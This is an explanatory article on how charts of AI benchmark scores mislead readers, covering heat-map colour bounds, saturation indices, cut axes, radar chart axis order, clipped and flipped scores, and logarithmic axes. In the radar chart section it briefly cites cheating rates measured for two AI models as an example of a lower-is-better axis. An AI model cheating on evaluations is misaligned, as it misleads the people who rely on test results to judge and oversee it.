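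Even with fixed bounds, colour shows exact values poorly. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a critical review of research on reading charts, describes earlier experiments in which people judged positions along a shared axis most accurately and colours least accurately. A heat map is useful for finding a pattern in hundreds of results, but dots on an axis are better for comparing five models.

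Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used observed bounds on a much larger scale. They collected results from 3,765 language and vision benchmarks and coloured each new record by

relative gain = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

The normalised gains on each benchmark always add up to 1, whether its record rose from 90% to 92% or from 20% to 90%. A benchmark with only two improvements therefore has an average gain of 0.5, and one with ten has an average of 0.1, so bright colours can mean that few people reported results.

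A new record also changes the colours of earlier gains. If the record rises from 50% to 60% to 70%, each gain has a normalised value of 0.5. If someone later reaches 90%, those two values fall to 0.25.

Ott and colleagues found a slight cluster of large gains on language benchmarks around 2018 and 2019, and suggest that language abilities may have jumped. Their map is reasonable evidence of when progress on each benchmark was concentrated, but not of how large that progress was. Ott and colleagues would have preferred to set floors using the scores of trivially simple programs and ceilings using those of, for example, human experts, but most benchmarks have no such data. Finding fixed bounds for thousands of benchmarks would have taken a great deal of research.

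### Are the top models really different?

Observed bounds do the most damage on benchmarks where the best models are almost level, and such benchmarks are common. Akhtar and colleagues, whose study of 60 benchmarks divides the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error, turn this ratio, R, into a saturation index:

index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise, and an index near 0 means it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study calls high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

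Suppose the first model scores 92% and the fifth 91% on a test with 1,000 questions. The study uses the square root of the number of questions, about 32, as the sample size, so the gap has a standard error of 7.0 points, R is 0.14 and the index is 0.98. With all 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.25 points, R would be 0.80 and the index would be 0.53, which counts as moderate. The gap is smaller than its standard error in both cases, but a heat map of only these two models, coloured by observed bounds, would give them colours from opposite ends of the scale.

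The threshold of 0.7 is strict in that it corresponds to a gap of 0.6 standard errors, whereas a gap normally has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant. By that test, some of the other 31 benchmarks may also fail to separate their top five models.

Kiela's chart uses "saturated" differently, to mean that AI has passed the human score. Models can all be above the human score and still differ clearly from one another. They can also be bunched together at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation if that score is not near the benchmark's ceiling. Unless the ceiling is marked on a chart, readers can't tell from a flat line whether models are near the ceiling or have stagnated below it.

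Akhtar and colleagues recommend publishing confidence intervals and the spread among the top models. Error bars are the simplest way to show this on a chart. They take up space and often make it unclear which model is best, which is appropriate if the data can't identify one. But when models answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores can be smaller than it looks from separate error bars, so a close comparison needs a confidence interval for that difference.

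### Bars on a cut axis

On a bar chart whose axis starts at 90%, a model with 92% gets a bar twice as long as a model with 91%. Subtracting a floor has the same effect. On a four-option test, raw scores of 30% and 35% normalise to 6.7 and 13.3, so the second bar becomes twice as long as the first, just as it would on a raw chart starting at 25%. Starting at 25% is defensible because a bar of no length then represents guessing. If the floor is instead the lowest observed score, a bar of no length represents only the worst model in the chart.

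*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) tested how cut axes affect readers. In the first experiment, 40 people saw charts whose axes started at 0, 25% or 50% and rated the size of the changes on a scale from 1 to 5. Starting at 25% instead of 0 raised the average rating by 0.36, and starting at 50% raised it further. The experiment found no significant difference between line charts and bar charts, although many designers consider cut axes more acceptable in line charts.

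Warning readers about the cut didn't reliably help. The second experiment, with 32 people, compared ordinary bars with bars that had a visible break or faded out at the bottom, and found no significant difference in the ratings. In the third, 25 people first typed in the values of the bars. They estimated the change equally well wherever the axis started, but still rated it as larger when the axis was cut. The groups were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit from warnings. The charts weren't about a real subject, so people who know a benchmark well may react differently.

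An axis that starts at 0 can hide an important change, and Correll and colleagues do not conclude that every axis should start there. For example, a chart of global temperatures that starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit makes warming almost invisible. Similarly, a rise from 97% to 99% is hard to see on an axis from 0 to 100%, even though it removes two thirds of the errors.

They advise designers to decide how large a difference matters and choose the axis accordingly. For benchmark scores, error bars help with that decision. If a close-up is necessary, a small second chart of the full range can show how much of the scale is missing, though it takes up space and readers may ignore it. Replacing the bars with dots removes the false comparison of lengths, but the results for line charts suggest that the gap will still look larger than on a full axis.

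### Why does the shape of a radar chart depend on the order of the tests?

A radar chart marks a model's score on each test along a separate axis from a central point, then joins the marks to make a polygon. The polygon's area depends on which tests are next to each other, so reordering the tests can enlarge the polygon and make the same scores look better overall.

With six equally spaced axes, the area is

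½ × sin 60° × (sum of the products of neighbouring scores)

The first part is the same for every model, so only the sum matters. The table gives this sum for three sets of scores with the same average.

| Scores in order round the chart | Average | Sum of products | Share of the full hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.48 | 41% |
| 0.6 on every axis | 0.6 | 2.16 | 36% |
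| 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 20% |

Placing the three strong tests next to each other gives the model about twice the area it gets when strong and weak tests alternate. A developer could therefore make a model look better by rearranging the axes without changing any score. Area also exaggerates overall differences, because doubling every score quadruples the area. *More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators* argues against using the area as a single overall score, which others have proposed.

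Scaling each axis of a radar chart from the lowest observed score to the highest makes the chart more misleading. The weakest model on a test sits at the centre of the chart on that axis, even if it scored 91% and the best scored 92%. A model that comes last on all six tests shrinks to a single point and seems to have no ability.

A fault can look like a strength if a chart doesn't flip an axis on which lower scores are better. If a radar chart showed Gray Swan's raw cheating rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%), Gemini's polygon would bulge outwards on that axis and Astra's would have a deep notch. The bulge would add the most area if the axis sat between two tests on which Gemini did well, because the area between neighbouring axes is proportional to the product of their scores.

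Some experimental evidence suggests that people find radar charts hard to read. When researchers compared them with two other circular designs for showing several indicators at once, people performed worst with the radar charts and liked them least. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* reports that people consistently underestimate areas. Radar charts are also among the hardest types for AI systems, according to *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026), a paper on designing charts for machine readers.

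Designers still disagree about whether to abandon radar charts. Their overlapping polygons soon become unreadable. Nightingale's *The Stellar Chart* suggests bar charts, or a separate circular chart for each case with the same order and axis limits. Significance's *Off the radar* warns that in other circular designs with an even number of categories, readers may compare opposite categories even if the pairing means nothing.

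A dot plot avoids these problems. It has a row for each test, a dot for each model and one horizontal axis with fixed bounds. Reordering the rows doesn't change the horizontal distance between any two dots, and the plot has room for error bars and marks for chance-level scores. The experiment with circular charts did not include dot plots, so the evidence for them is the more general finding that people judge positions on a shared axis well. A dot plot doesn't give readers a compact shape to remember, and one with 30 tests needs a tall page.

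### Clipped scores and unlabelled flips

Clipping negative scores to zero can put a bend in a straight line. Suppose successive versions of a model score 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% on a four-option test. With a floor of 25%, the normalised scores rise in equal steps from −13.3 to 13.3. After clipping, they become 0, 0, 0, 6.7 and 13.3, so the model seems to make no progress across the first three versions and then suddenly start improving.

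Clipping scores at the ceiling can also hide progress. If the ceiling is a human score, results of 85, 95, 105 and 115 become 85, 95, 100 and 100. Readers may see a plateau where the models were still improving at the same rate.

The best remedy for clipped points is to extend the axis below 0 and above 100. Readers may then need a note explaining how a test score can be negative. If one extreme result squeezes the others together, a designer can keep the axis at 0 to 100 and mark each clipped point with an arrow and its true value, though this adds some clutter.

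Flipped scores need clear labels. Suppose a model's hallucination rate falls from 70% to 30%. The flipped score rises from 30 to 70, and under the title "Hallucination" the improvement would look like a decline. A clumsy but clear label such as "100 minus hallucination rate (higher is better)" prevents this. If lower is better for every measure on the chart, it is simpler to plot the original rates and say so in a note. This also preserves the ratios between scores, which flipping can shrink.

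Inverting the axis while keeping the original numbers is riskier, because many readers look at the direction of a line before they look at the axis. *Toward a Machine Bertin* describes a test in which inverted axes misled most or all of ten AI models that read images, while truncated axes misled seven. Of the charts in Misviz, a collection in *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025), 1.2% had an inverted axis and 8.7% had a truncated one. These shares depend on how the researchers chose the charts, so they don't show how common either fault is in reports on AI.

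### How can an axis bend a trend?

The spacing of an axis can make the same results look like slowing, steady or accelerating progress. The table shows results for five imaginary models, released a year apart, on a test where guessing earns no points.

| Year | Correct answers | Log-odds | Correct answers per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 88.1% | 2 | 7.4 |
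| 4 | 95.3% | 3 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 4 | 54.6 |

The yearly gain falls from 23 percentage points to 3 when scores are plotted as percentages, stays constant in log-odds, and grows from 1.7 to 34.5 in correct answers per mistake.

A logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the value by the same number, has a similar effect. Stanford HAI uses one for the number of parameters in AI models and the computing power used to train them, and explains that it reflects exponential growth. Growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line on this axis. On an ordinary axis, the largest recent models would be so far above the earlier ones that almost all of those would appear near the bottom of the chart. The logarithmic axis makes the early years readable, but a reader who misses the label could mistake a tenfold increase for a modest one.

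For test scores, a useful compromise is to space the axis by log-odds but label it in percentages, such as 50%, 90% and 99%. Readers can then look up the actual scores and see that the axis is stretched near the top. Many people will find such an axis unfamiliar. If a claim about acceleration depends on the chart, a plot of the ordinary percentages beside it is worth the extra space.
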